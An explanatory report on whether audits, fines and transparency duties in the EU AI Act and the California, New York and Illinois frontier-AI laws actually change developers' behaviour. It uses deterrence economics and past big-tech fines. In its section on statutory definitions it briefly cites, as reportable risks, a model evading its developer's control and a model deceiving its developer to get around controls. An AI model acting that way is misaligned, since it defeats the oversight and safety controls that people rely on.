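# Can audits, fines and transparency duties bind powerful AI companies?

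## What do these laws require, and what would it mean for them to bind?

The laws that govern the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) work mainly through disclosure and penalties. They let a company build and release a model, require it to publish or report certain facts, and allow the state to fine it afterwards for a breach. They apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, of which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. The European Union has the AI Act, and in the United States, California has passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (usually called SB 53), New York the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and Illinois the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act.

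All four rely on after-the-fact enforcement, in which a company acts first and the state penalises it later if it broke a duty or caused harm. Speed limits work this way. No official approves a journey in advance, but a camera may catch a driver who speeds. The alternative is prior approval, which forbids an activity until a regulator has agreed to it. A drug company, for example, must submit trial results and wait for the regulator's approval before selling a new medicine.

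When regulators act only after harm occurs, they don't have to judge every product in advance, and companies avoid the delay. This works well for modest, frequent harms, because later companies can learn from what early offenders had to pay. It works much less well for a rare disaster, since nobody can undo the losses and the company may not have the money to cover them.

Illinois comes a little closer to requiring a permit. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars a large developer from operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file, and New York has a similar rule. But the statement lists names, addresses, owners and contacts, none of which depends on what the model can do.

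### The legal tools

Some of the tools in this area produce information. A transparency duty is a legal duty to publish information or report it to a regulator, such as the duty to put nutrition labels on cereal packets. A compliance report is a company's own account of how it met a rule, like a taxpayer's tax return. In a third-party audit, an outside body examines a company's claims or conduct against stated criteria. A vehicle inspection is an everyday example, in which the owner pays the garage but does not write the checklist it follows.

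Other tools put pressure on a company that has broken a rule. A fine makes the company pay money. An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it, such as requiring a bar to turn its music off at midnight. A consent order is a settlement in which a company accepts binding conditions, often with years of outside monitoring. For example, a restaurant that keeps failing hygiene inspections might stay open by agreeing to retrain its cooks and admit an inspector every month for two years. It would face a further penalty if it broke the agreement.

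### What the four laws require

The three state laws closely resemble one another. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, describes them as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A safety framework is a published document in which a company states which severe risks it tests for and what it will do about them.

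The shared definitions first appeared in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, has more than $500 million in annual revenue. The laws concern "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

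The EU Act applies more broadly. Every provider of a general-purpose AI model, the Act's term for a model that can do many tasks and be built into many products, has basic duties. Heavier duties apply to models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The AI Office, a body within the European Commission, supervises these providers.

| | EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois Act |
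|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | Summary of training data | Safety framework; report with each new model | Same as California | Same, plus audit summary and redacted audit report |
| Reported to the state | Technical documents on request; serious incidents, for systemic-risk models | Critical incidents within 15 days; quarterly summaries of risk from internal use | Critical incidents within 72 hours; quarterly summaries; ownership details | Same as New York |
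| Outside audit | No yearly audit; AI Office can commission an evaluation | No | No | Yes, every year |
| Enforcer | European Commission, through the AI Office | Attorney General | Attorney General; a new state office collects reports | Attorney General; the emergency management agency also collects reports |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York |
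| Start | Duties August 2025; enforcement powers August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties 1 January 2028 |

As of early December 2026, only the EU Act and SB 53 are in force. New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that this version lowered the maximum fines, which had been $10 million and $30 million.

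The EU has by far the strongest formal powers. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes them as escalating steps. The Office can demand documents. If those are not enough, it can evaluate the model, with independent experts and access that includes source code. It can then require the company to fix a problem, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the market. A company can also offer commitments, which the Commission may make legally binding, similar to a consent order. The Office has held these powers for only four months.

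For Alphabet, Google's parent, Christoph puts the 3% ceiling at more than €9 billion. The American ceilings are far lower. A single $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company large enough to face it, though a company can be fined for each of several violations. The penalty clause in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* also covers only large frontier developers, although smaller ones have to report incidents too. The clause provides only for fines, and only the Attorney General can sue to collect them. An injunction would have to be based on some other law.

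The state laws require companies to report a "critical safety incident", but they define the term narrowly. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The definition also includes one kind of warning sign that requires no injury, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must materially raise catastrophic risk.

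All three states also make it a violation for a large developer to break its own safety framework. This turns the company's promises into legal duties, but the company still writes them. The statutes list ten topics that a framework must address, including the danger thresholds the company uses and how it reviews safeguards before release, but they do not set the thresholds.

Illinois's audit has the same limits. The auditor may have no financial interest in the company, and the company may not tie the fee to the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, but the company can require that they stay on its premises and can restrict note-taking. The report states whether the company has substantially complied, describes material deviations and assesses internal controls. The company has itself written a good part of what the auditor checks. As *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business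 and Human Rights, 2026) explains, these audits confirm that companies comply with their own standards.

### What it means for a rule to bind

A rule binds a company when the company acts differently than it would have without the rule. A company can therefore comply fully with a law that has no effect on it. For example, nearly every shop would comply with a rule against selling milk a year past its date, but nearly all of them would behave the same way without it.

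The difference has to lie in the conduct that the rule is meant to govern. Suppose a developer hires a compliance team and writes a ninety-page policy, then releases the same model on the same day with the same safeguards. The law has certainly changed something, but the company's handling of risk is where it was. Scholars of regulation call this symbolic compliance: policies, offices and paperwork satisfy a rule in form while the regulated conduct stays the same. (The line is not always sharp. A compliance officer hired for show may later win an argument about a release date.)

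Measuring any of this requires guessing what the company would have done otherwise, which is unusually hard with AI companies because they often promised beforehand what the law later required. In the findings that open SB 53, California's legislators acknowledged that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) contains the same finding. Both legislatures added that not every developer was providing consistent and sufficient information, so they did expect the laws to change something. The overlap between the laws and existing practice is not a coincidence. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, reviewed American bills through June 2026 and found that the most demanding ones had failed while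 more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law.

So a framework on a company's website in 2026 is weak evidence that SB 53 caused the company to publish it. But the prospect of legislation may have influenced some earlier promises, since companies may adopt voluntary policies because they expect a statute or hope to prevent one. They may also prepare early once a statute has passed. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a memorandum from the law firm Skadden, suggest that developers consider a trial audit before Illinois requires an actual one. A company that took this advice in 2027 would be responding to a duty that had not yet taken effect.

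There is also no good comparison group. In pollution control, researchers can compare factories under a rule with similar factories outside it. But there are few frontier developers, and they sell the same models nearly everywhere. George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center expects many of them to follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are, much as global companies did with the EU's privacy law. If that is right, the laws will affect how these companies behave even where they don't apply, so researchers won't be able to observe the same company without their influence.

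The most informative cases are probably those in which a company has come to have a strong reason to break a promise. Before these laws, a company could quietly drop a voluntary commitment. Under SB 53, it must publish any material change to its framework within 30 days, with a justification, and it risks a fine if it ignores the existing framework instead of changing it. Signs that the laws bind would include a release delayed because testing had not finished, or a safeguard kept after a competitor dropped its own. But punishing broken promises could also lead companies to promise less, since a vague framework is harder to break than an exact one.

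### From a duty to a decision

The threat of a later penalty changes what a company does only if five conditions hold in turn: the duty is clear, the company's conduct is visible, someone detects the violation, the sanction hurts the company, and the prospect of that sanction changes its decision. In a hypothetical case, a developer's framework promises that outside biologists will test each new model for two weeks before release. A rival announces a launch, and the developer's managers consider cutting the test to three days.

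The duty is clear because the framework gives a number; a promise of "appropriate external testing" would be hard to break. The conduct is partly visible because the company has to publish a summary of how far outside evaluators were involved, although the summary might omit the number of days. Detection requires someone to compare the summary with the promise and ask questions, or an employee to report the shortcut. The California and Illinois laws protect certain employees who report, but the RAISE Act has no such clause. The sanction could be a fine of up to $1 million, plus any reaction from customers, investors and the company's own staff when they hear of it. The decision changes only if the managers foresee all of this and keep the two weeks of testing.

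If any step in the chain fails, the law does not bind. Even an enormous fine has no effect if nobody can learn of the breach. Success is hard to observe because managers who are deterred never produce a case to count. A law that produces few fines may therefore be working very well or not at all.

The largest developers are also dominant companies. They have money, private knowledge, and legal and political resources, and governments depend on them. These advantages could weaken each link.

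1. Clear duty: a company with lobbyists and rare technical knowledge can help to shape a rule so loose, or so close to its existing habits, that hardly anything counts as a breach.
2. Visible conduct: most of the relevant work happens on the company's own computers, and the state laws let it redact trade secrets and security details from what it publishes.
3. Detection: the company can outbid any regulator for specialists, so the people most able to recognise a breach tend to work for it.
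4. A sanction that hurts: a sum that would close a small firm may be a minor expense for a giant, whose lawyers can also postpone payment for years.
5. Changed decision: a government that relies on a company's models for defence or economic growth may hesitate to slow it down, and managers who know this can discount the threat.

Size also makes a company easier to bind in some ways. A large company cannot easily escape a judgment by going bankrupt, journalists watch it closely, and any of its thousands of employees might reveal a violation. Which effects are stronger is an empirical question, and the answer may differ from one link to the next.

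### Three views of the laws

Some people see these laws as a sound first step. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* describes SB 53 as a way to start with structured transparency, build the evidence for later regulation and make voluntary commitments enforceable. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* reports that supporters consider the law a critical first step.

Others think the paperwork mostly lends public approval to decisions the companies would have made anyway, because companies write their own standards, report on themselves and face small fines if caught. They can point to CSIS's finding about which bills survived.

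A third camp thinks these laws do more harm than good. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, put the RAISE Act on its "AI Terrible Ten" list of state policies and warned of mountains of paperwork and unclear reporting requirements. In these critics' view, a rule that binds companies would still be a mistake if it slowed useful work without making a disaster less likely.

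## When is a fine large enough to change a company's decision?

A company that cares only about money will break a rule when it expects to gain more from doing so than it will have to pay. The economist Gary Becker built a theory of law enforcement on this idea in *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968). He assumed that people break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from spending their time and money on something else. The theory covers tax evasion and speeding as well as robbery.

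Suppose a company gains G from a breach and keeps that gain even if it is caught. With probability p, it must also pay a fine of F. The expected penalty is pF, so the breach is profitable on average whenever G is larger than pF. For example, a one-in-ten chance of a $10 million fine is an expected penalty of $1 million.

Delay makes a fine cheaper, because the company can invest the money until it has to pay. If its investments earn a yearly return of r, a company that owes F in t years needs to set aside only F/(1 + r)^t today. So the breach pays when

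G > pF / (1 + r)^t

G is only the extra profit a company makes by breaking the rule, which is usually much less than its profit from the whole product.

### A worked example

In the earlier example, a developer's managers want to cut the promised two weeks of outside testing to three days to keep up with a rival. Suppose that releasing early is worth $200 million, mostly from customers who would otherwise sign up with the rival. SB 53 caps the fine for one violation at $1 million, so the company would come out at least $199 million ahead even if its managers were certain it would be fined.

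A fine on the EU's scale can change the decision. If the shortcut also breaches the EU Act and the developer has an annual turnover of $30 billion, the maximum fine is 3% of turnover, or $900 million. The shortcut then stops being worthwhile once the chance of paying exceeds 22% ($200 million divided by $900 million). But if the company's lawyers can postpone payment for five years, and the company earns 10% a year on the money in the meantime, the fine costs only about $559 million in today's money. The chance of paying then has to exceed 36% before the shortcut stops being worthwhile.

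The American figures depend heavily on how a court counts violations. California's penalty clause ties each fine to the severity of the violation but doesn't say how to count violations. A developer that cut the test short and then published a summary claiming two full weeks would seem to have committed at least two, by breaking its framework and by making a false statement. The maximum fine would be $11 million if the Attorney General could count each of the eleven missing days as a violation, and it could reach billions of dollars if every customer who used the under-tested model counted as one.

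| Penalty | Cost in today's money | Chance of paying needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 violation at $1 million | $1 million | Cannot deter |
| 11 violations at $1 million | $11 million | Cannot deter |
| 1,000 violations at $1 million | $1 billion | 20% |
| 3% of turnover, paid at once | $900 million | 22% |
| 3% of turnover, paid after five years | $559 million | 36% |

California would have to fine a company for more than 200 violations at the maximum rate to outweigh the $200 million gain, even if payment were certain and immediate. New York would need 68 violations, because its maximum fine rises to $3 million after the first. The European Commission can order a company to withdraw its model. Unlike a fine, such an order reduces the gain itself (G), because the company loses some of the early sales for which it broke the rule.

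In Becker's model, the ideal fine equals the harm the offence does to others plus the cost of catching the offender, and anyone who gains more than this should commit the offence and pay. If the shorter test caused only $50 million of expected harm, a developer that gained $200 million from it could compensate everyone and still be better off. People who think AI rules cost more than they are worth might accept fines of this kind. But nobody can reliably estimate the expected harm from skipping a test for a rare disaster.

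This ideal fine also does not depend on the offender's wealth. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham, whom Becker cites, wanted fines to be a share of the offender's fortune. The EU's use of a percentage of turnover is closer to Bentham's idea. It helps deter breaches mainly because larger companies tend to have more to gain from them.

### How likely is a penalty?

If companies respond only to the chance of being caught multiplied by the size of the fine (pF), the state can save money by catching very few of them and fining those few enormously, because investigators are expensive and a larger fine costs the state almost nothing. Becker recognised this, but noted that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is very severe. His evidence on serious crime in the United States also suggested that offenders respond more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the punishment.

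The chance of a penalty is hard to measure because nobody has a record of the breaches that stayed hidden. Some of the best evidence comes from accounting, where Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron. After Enron's fraud came to light in late 2001, Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors. Those auditors had a strong reason to examine the accounts closely, as did journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls).

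Dyck and colleagues compared 353 large American companies that Andersen had audited with 2,404 that it had not. They counted the frauds that began before the scandal and surfaced by the end of 2003. Suppose, in round numbers, that 6% of Andersen's former clients were found to have committed fraud, against 2% of the other companies. If the two groups were equally dishonest and the extra scrutiny of Andersen's former clients exposed every fraud, ordinary scrutiny would catch only one in three.

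The study's best estimate was 33%, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%. Individual measures ranged from 29%, for frauds that auditors helped to expose, to 52%, for cases that led to enforcement by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator. Nearly all of these companies settled before a verdict, so the study strictly concerns alleged fraud.

The assumption that Andersen's clients were as dishonest as other companies looks sound. Before the scandal, they scored no worse on any of eight measures of fraud, and from 2004 to 2006, when the extra attention had faded, the two groups again looked alike. The assumption that the scrutiny exposed every fraud is surely too strong. Some must have stayed hidden, so the true detection rate is probably below one in three.

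With a one-in-three chance of being fined, the expected penalty in the worked example is $300 million if the developer pays at once, which is enough to deter the shortcut. With a five-year delay, it falls to $186 million and the shortcut becomes profitable. Even the largest fine available under the EU Act is therefore close to the break-even point.

Detection is also only the first step towards a penalty. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, studied all 585 companies that the SEC and the Justice Department pursued for false accounts between 1978 and 2002. Only 231 of them, or 39%, had to pay a fine or civil settlement. If the same share applied to the one in three that get caught, the chance of paying would be about 13%, and the expected penalty would drop to roughly $120 million even without delay. (The two studies cover different cases, so this is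 only a rough illustration.)

Karpoff and colleagues also give a more optimistic estimate of the chance of getting caught. There were 40% as many enforcement actions as corrections to published accounts, so if half of those corrections were innocent, the chance would be 80%. They call these estimates very rough. The calculation also leaves out frauds that nobody found, because a company that corrects its accounts has already revealed the error.

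There is no comparable estimate for AI, and the chance of detection may well be lower. Public companies publish accounts in a standard form, and short sellers and lawyers can make money by finding errors in them. Dyck and colleagues estimated that 47% of securities fraud was detected at large companies but only 29% at smaller ones, where lawyers had less to gain. Few people would profit from discovering that an AI company's biological-weapons test took three days instead of fourteen.

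### Who pays, and from what?

So far the example has treated the company as one person who receives the gain and pays the fine, but managers make the decision and shareholders bear most of the cost. Suppose the executive in charge of the release will receive a $5 million bonus for beating the rival and owns 0.1% of the company. The executive's share of a $900 million fine is $900,000. Even if the fine is certain, the executive profits from breaking the rule while the company loses heavily. Dyck and colleagues similarly argue that managers who own little stock may commit fraud even when it costs the company more than it brings in.

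Conversely, a manager who expects to be made the scapegoat may refuse a risk that would be profitable for the company. In either case, raising the fine on the company may do less than expected if the managers' incentives differ from the company's, which is one argument for holding managers personally liable.

A fine or a damages award also cannot take more than the company has. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause an accident costing $100,000. This person will treat the accident as if it cost only $30,000, since they have nothing more to lose. Likewise, an electric company with $100 million in assets might spend too little on the safety of a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses.

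A company can't lose more than it owns. Today's regulatory fines are too small for the largest AI developers to come near that limit, but damages from lawsuits after a catastrophe could exceed it. Suppose a developer has $100 billion in assets, and a release carries a one-in-1,000 risk of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the company's own expected loss is only $100 million. If a safeguard that removed the risk cost $500 million, it would be well worth the money to society, but a company that considered only its own liability wouldn't buy it.

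The problem is less severe under a negligence rule, which makes companies pay only if they were careless. A company that takes proper care then avoids liability completely. Under strict liability, a company must pay for any harm it causes, so taking care only makes it less likely to have to pay. In Shavell's model, companies with too few assets to cover the harm will sometimes take full care under a negligence rule but not under strict liability.

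Compulsory insurance is one remedy, because the premium makes a company pay for the whole expected loss in advance. But this works only if insurers can see how careful their customers are. Shavell imagines a power company worth $200 million that the state requires to buy $1 billion of cover. If the insurer can't tell how well the company trains its plant operators, poor training won't raise the premium, and the company may take less care than it would with its own $200 million at stake. Similarly, a company insuring AI developers could easily check whether a developer had hired outside testers, but it would struggle to judge how thorough they were.

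The state could instead require safety measures before a company begins a dangerous activity. Then it doesn't matter whether the company could pay for a disaster. But the regulator has to know which measures to require, and a company that has followed the rules still has no reason to consider the remaining risk when it decides whether to go ahead.

### When does reputation add to the penalty?

A company that breaks the law may also lose customers and investors. For accounting fraud, this loss can be much larger than the fine. The companies in the study by Karpoff, Lee and Martin paid an average of $23.5 million in legal penalties, but they lost 38% of their market value when news of the misconduct came out. About a quarter of that loss was the share price adjusting to accurate figures, and 9% reflected expected legal penalties. Karpoff and colleagues attribute the remaining two-thirds to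 lost reputation, meaning that investors, customers and suppliers would demand better terms or take their business elsewhere. This reputational loss was more than seven times the legal penalties.

For pollution, by contrast, Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that companies lost only about as much market value as they had to pay in legal penalties. The study covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, with documented fines for 148 of them, according to a summary of the same title by the asset manager Mirova. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis and got the same result. Share prices fell by less in more recent cases, and there was still no significant loss of reputation on average.

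The likely reason is that the victims are different. A company that falsifies its accounts deceives the investors and lenders it depends on, and they will trust it less next time. Pollution mostly hurts people who live nearby, while the company's customers get the same product at the same price. Karpoff, Lee and Martin's results fit this explanation, since reputational losses were larger for companies that relied more on trust and less on written contracts.

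Whether an AI company loses customers over a violation may depend on whom the violation harms. If a developer lied to business customers about how it protected their data, many of them would probably leave. But if it skipped a test of whether its model could help someone build biological weapons, most of the people at risk would not be customers, and the model would work just as well for those who were. This suggests that fear of reputational damage will deter companies least from taking the catastrophic risks that the American state laws cover. Still, such a violation might frighten customers or investors enough to react, and they could learn of it through an investigation even if the fine was tiny.

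Where reputation adds little, deterrence depends on the legal penalty, which can be hard to predict. *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs* (Lott, Karpoff and Rankine, 1999) could explain very little of the variation in what polluters paid, and found that penalties did not depend significantly on company size. A manager applying Becker's formula would have struggled to estimate F.

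### Can a small fine make things worse?

In Becker's model, a fine that is too small does nothing, but one experiment suggests that it can increase the behaviour it punishes. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports a 20-week study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. The centres closed at 4 p.m., but the contract with parents had no terms on late pickups, and a teacher stayed with any remaining children.

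For four weeks the researchers only counted late parents. Then six of the centres, chosen at random, introduced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents who came at least ten minutes late. The other four changed nothing. After 12 weeks the six centres dropped the fine, and the researchers kept counting for another four weeks.

Before the fine, these six centres averaged 8 late pickups a week each. The average rose to about 16 while the fine was in force, and to about 19 after it ended. At the four centres without a fine, the average fell from 10 to 9 to 8 over the same three periods.

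Gneezy and Rustichini give two possible explanations. The first is that parents felt guilty about abusing the teacher's extra time when they saw it as a favour, but felt free to buy as much as they liked once it had a price. The second is that parents hadn't known what would happen if they were late too often, and perhaps worried that the centre would expel their child. They learned from the fine that the worst consequence was 10 shekels, and they still knew this after the fine was gone.

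Both explanations fit the data, and neither implies that fines always backfire. Gneezy and Rustichini expected a large enough fine to keep parents on time. The fine in their experiment was small compared with the monthly fee of 1,400 shekels, and much less than the 75-shekel fine for illegal parking. The parents also knew the teacher would notice if they were late, so the experiment can't show how people respond to an uncertain penalty.

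*Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) found the opposite effect among companies. An additional fine for water pollution cut violations across the state by about two-thirds over the following year. Much of the drop came from other plants, whose managers saw the fine and concluded that the regulator was serious about enforcement. But these companies already knew that they could be fined, while the day-care penalty was new. SB 53 is closer to the day-care case in this respect, because it introduces penalties for breaking promises that used to be voluntary.

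The guilt explanation probably applies only weakly to a large company. Some employees may see a safety promise as a moral commitment, and a small fine could make it easier for their colleagues to treat breaking it as a business expense. But a company facing a $200 million decision is likely to have already compared the financial costs and benefits.

The information explanation applies much better to AI developers, and it can also account for the difference between the two studies. The polluters learned that the regulator was stricter than they had thought, while the parents learned that the day-care centre was more lenient than they had feared. The first penalties under the new laws will likewise show AI developers how strict enforcement is. If a state fines a developer $50,000 for a serious breach, other developers may become less careful than they were when they didn't know how the state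 would respond.

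## Have large fines changed how big technology companies behave?

American and European regulators have fined large technology companies for years over privacy, competition and online content. Some of those companies, such as Google, Meta and Amazon, now build AI models. In most of these cases the fined company changed a product, usually because a regulator had ordered the change or banned the practice. It often made the change long before it paid the fine, if it paid at all.

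| Company and subject | Fine | What became of the fine |
|---|---|---|
| Google, shopping results (EU competition law) | €2.42 billion, 2017 | The EU's top court upheld it in 2024 |
| Facebook, breach of a privacy order (US) | $5 billion, 2019 | Facebook paid in 2020 |
| Amazon, targeted advertising (EU privacy law) | €746 million, 2021 | A court annulled it in March 2026 |
| Meta, targeted advertising (EU privacy law) | €390 million, 2022 | Unpaid in April 2026, pending appeal |
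| Meta, data transfers to the US (EU privacy law) | €1.2 billion, 2023 | Unpaid in April 2026, pending appeal |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT (EU privacy law, in Italy) | €15 million, 2024 | A court annulled it in March 2026 |
| Apple, app store terms (Digital Markets Act) | €500 million, 2025 | Apple challenged it in court |
| Meta, advertising choices (Digital Markets Act) | €200 million, 2025 | Meta challenged it in court |
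| X, deceptive design and transparency (Digital Services Act) | €120 million, 2025 | X challenged it in court |

### Facebook's two privacy orders

In 2012 Facebook (now Meta) accepted a consent order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency. The FTC had accused it of misleading users about how much of their data other companies' apps could see. Facebook paid nothing, but it agreed not to mislead users again, to run a privacy programme, and to hire an outside firm to assess that programme every two years.

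The assessor, the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), found in 2017 that Facebook's privacy controls "were operating with sufficient effectiveness" in the two years to February 2017, according to EPIC (2018), the privacy group that obtained a redacted copy of the report. Yet CBS News reported that during those two years Facebook's executives had learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misappropriated users' data. The leak affected up to 87 million people. It is unclear whether Facebook had told PwC about it.

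According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2019), Facebook began violating the order almost immediately. Its main privacy page had carried a warning that friends' apps could collect users' data. Four months after the order became final, Facebook removed the warning but kept sharing the data. It promised to stop in April 2014, but the FTC alleged that it continued with some apps until at least June 2018. That date was three months after newspapers exposed Cambridge Analytica and a year before the FTC announced a penalty, so the scandal and the investigation probably did more to end the sharing than the fine did.

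Facebook's $5 billion penalty was almost 20 times larger than any earlier privacy penalty worldwide. The National Interest put it at 9% of the company's 2018 revenue and about 23% of its profit. Yet Facebook's share price rose on news of the settlement. In *Facebook Gets Off Easy in FTC Settlement*, Weissman took the rise as a sign that the company had escaped lightly.

The rise in Facebook's share price doesn't show that the $5 billion penalty was harmless to the company. Share prices respond to the difference between the news and what investors expected, and Facebook had told investors three months earlier to expect a penalty of $3 billion to $5 billion. The increase suggests that they had feared something worse, such as limits on how Facebook could make money from personal data.

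The settlement contained few such limits, which was the main objection of Rohit Chopra, one of two commissioners who voted against it. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (2019) traced the violations directly to Facebook's advertising business, which earns money by watching what users do. Chopra later wrote in *Lessons from the FTC's Facebook Saga* (The Regulatory Review, 2022) that the order let Facebook decide how much data to collect as long as it created a paper trail, which is a charge of symbolic compliance. The three commissioners in the majority replied in *Statement of Chairman Joe Simons* (Simons, Phillips and Wilson, 2019) that the settlement went far beyond what the FTC could expect to win after years in court. Both sides could be right, since the best available settlement may still leave the cause of the problem in place.

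The new order, which lasts 20 years, goes further than the old one. Facebook must review the privacy effects of every new product before launch. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, must certify compliance every quarter and faces personal penalties for a false certificate. The assessor must gather its own evidence instead of relying mainly on what managers say, and the FTC can remove the assessor. The order also forbids some conduct, such as targeting advertising with phone numbers that people gave for security purposes.

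The evidence on how well this has worked is mixed. MLex, a regulatory news service, reported that the first independent assessment under the new order found gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme, which at least suggests a more critical assessor than in 2017. But PwC had already become more critical before the new order existed. According to The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy*, PwC wrote in an unfinished report of June 2019 that it would have judged the controls ineffective. The FTC was already investigating Facebook by then. In 2023 the FTC accused Meta of breaking the new order too, and proposed to stop it from profiting from the data of users under 18.

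### Who has paid Europe's privacy fines?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018 and allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover. By 1 March 2026, regulators had imposed 2,685 fines worth about €6.11 billion, according to a count by the law firm CMS (2026). Ireland's Data Protection Commission imposed about two-thirds of that amount. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company that operates across Europe answers mainly to the regulator in the country where it has its European headquarters. Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft and TikTok all have theirs in Ireland.

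Ireland has collected about €20 million of its €4.04 billion, or half of one per cent. The list on the Data Protection Commission's *Fines* page, last updated in April 2026, shows a sharp split between the largest technology companies and everyone else:

| | Fined | Paid | Share paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, WhatsApp, TikTok, LinkedIn and Twitter | €4.03 billion | €17.45 million | 0.4% |
| Everyone else (councils, health bodies, banks and others) | €3.3 million | €2.6 million | 80% |

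Much of the gap is due to Irish law, under which a fine becomes payable only when a court confirms it, and an appeal stops collection until the court has decided. Nearly all the money the technology companies have paid was for one €17 million fine on Meta. WhatsApp received a €225 million fine in August 2021 and still had an appeal pending more than four and a half years later. At the 10% yearly return used in the earlier example, a delay that long cuts the real cost of a fine by more than a third.

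These figures mostly measure delay, and the courts may still uphold the fines. The privacy group noyb interprets them more harshly, saying that Ireland has in effect not enforced the GDPR against large American companies (quoted in PPC Land, 2026). But some companies have changed their conduct while their fines were still in dispute.

The clearest case is Amazon, which changed its practices after a regulator's order but has so far not paid the accompanying fine. In 2021 Luxembourg's regulator, the CNPD, ordered Amazon to change how it used personal data for targeted advertising and fined it €746 million, which Reuters' *Win for Amazon as Luxembourg court scraps record $854 million privacy fine* (2026) described as a record. A Luxembourg court annulled the fine in March 2026. The EU's top court had changed the test for imposing fines since the CNPD's decision, and the regulator must now consider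 whether Amazon was at least negligent. The CNPD (2026) reports that the Luxembourg court upheld almost all of its findings about the breaches, and that Amazon had obeyed the order before the hearing.

### Meta's four versions of the same advertising

Meta changed more slowly, and each time it tried to keep as much of its tracking for advertising as it could. It tracks what people do on Facebook and Instagram to choose which advertisements to show them, and the GDPR requires a legal justification for this. Meta first argued that it needed the data to fulfil its contract with users. In December 2022 the Irish regulator rejected that argument, fined Meta €390 million and ordered it to comply.

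In April 2023 Meta kept the tracking but switched to another justification, its own "legitimate interests". Norway's regulator considered this a continuing breach and referred it to the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators. In October 2023 the Board ordered a ban on using either justification anywhere in the EU, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein. The EU's General Court upheld that decision in December 2026, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Targeted advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2026).

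Within days of the ban, Meta introduced its third version, which asked European users either to consent to tracking or to pay a monthly subscription. In July 2024, the European Commission told Meta that this choice seemed to break a different law, the Digital Markets Act, which sets rules for a few dominant platforms that it calls gatekeepers. That November, Meta added a free option with less personalised advertising, and in April 2025 the Commission fined it €200 million for the months before the change. Under threat of further daily penalties, Meta agreed in December 2025 to offer users a clearer choice.

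Meta's European users have more control than they had in 2022, but this took three years, two fines and a ban. Meta responded to the €390 million fine only by making a new legal argument for the same conduct. The ban forced it to change what it offered.

### Did online tracking fall?

Studies of many websites can show whether a law changed behaviour beyond the companies that regulators singled out. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking* (Miller, Lukic and Skiera, 2024) followed 294 website publishers from May 2017 to December 2019. It compared the number of trackers, software that records what visitors do, used by publishers under the GDPR and publishers outside it. Tracking grew in both groups but grew less under the GDPR, leaving about four fewer trackers per publisher than there would otherwise have been, a reduction of 14.79%. The law had the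 largest effect on trackers that collect and share personal data, and little effect on advertising trackers.

*Privacy and Market Concentration*, a study of more than 27,000 websites, found a similar initial drop. In the week after the GDPR took effect, sites cut their use of outside web technology companies by 15% for EU visitors. The overall reduction had disappeared by the end of 2018, though it lasted in the advertising category, which regulators watched most closely. The two results may be compatible, because a reduction compared with other publishers can persist even as the total recovers.

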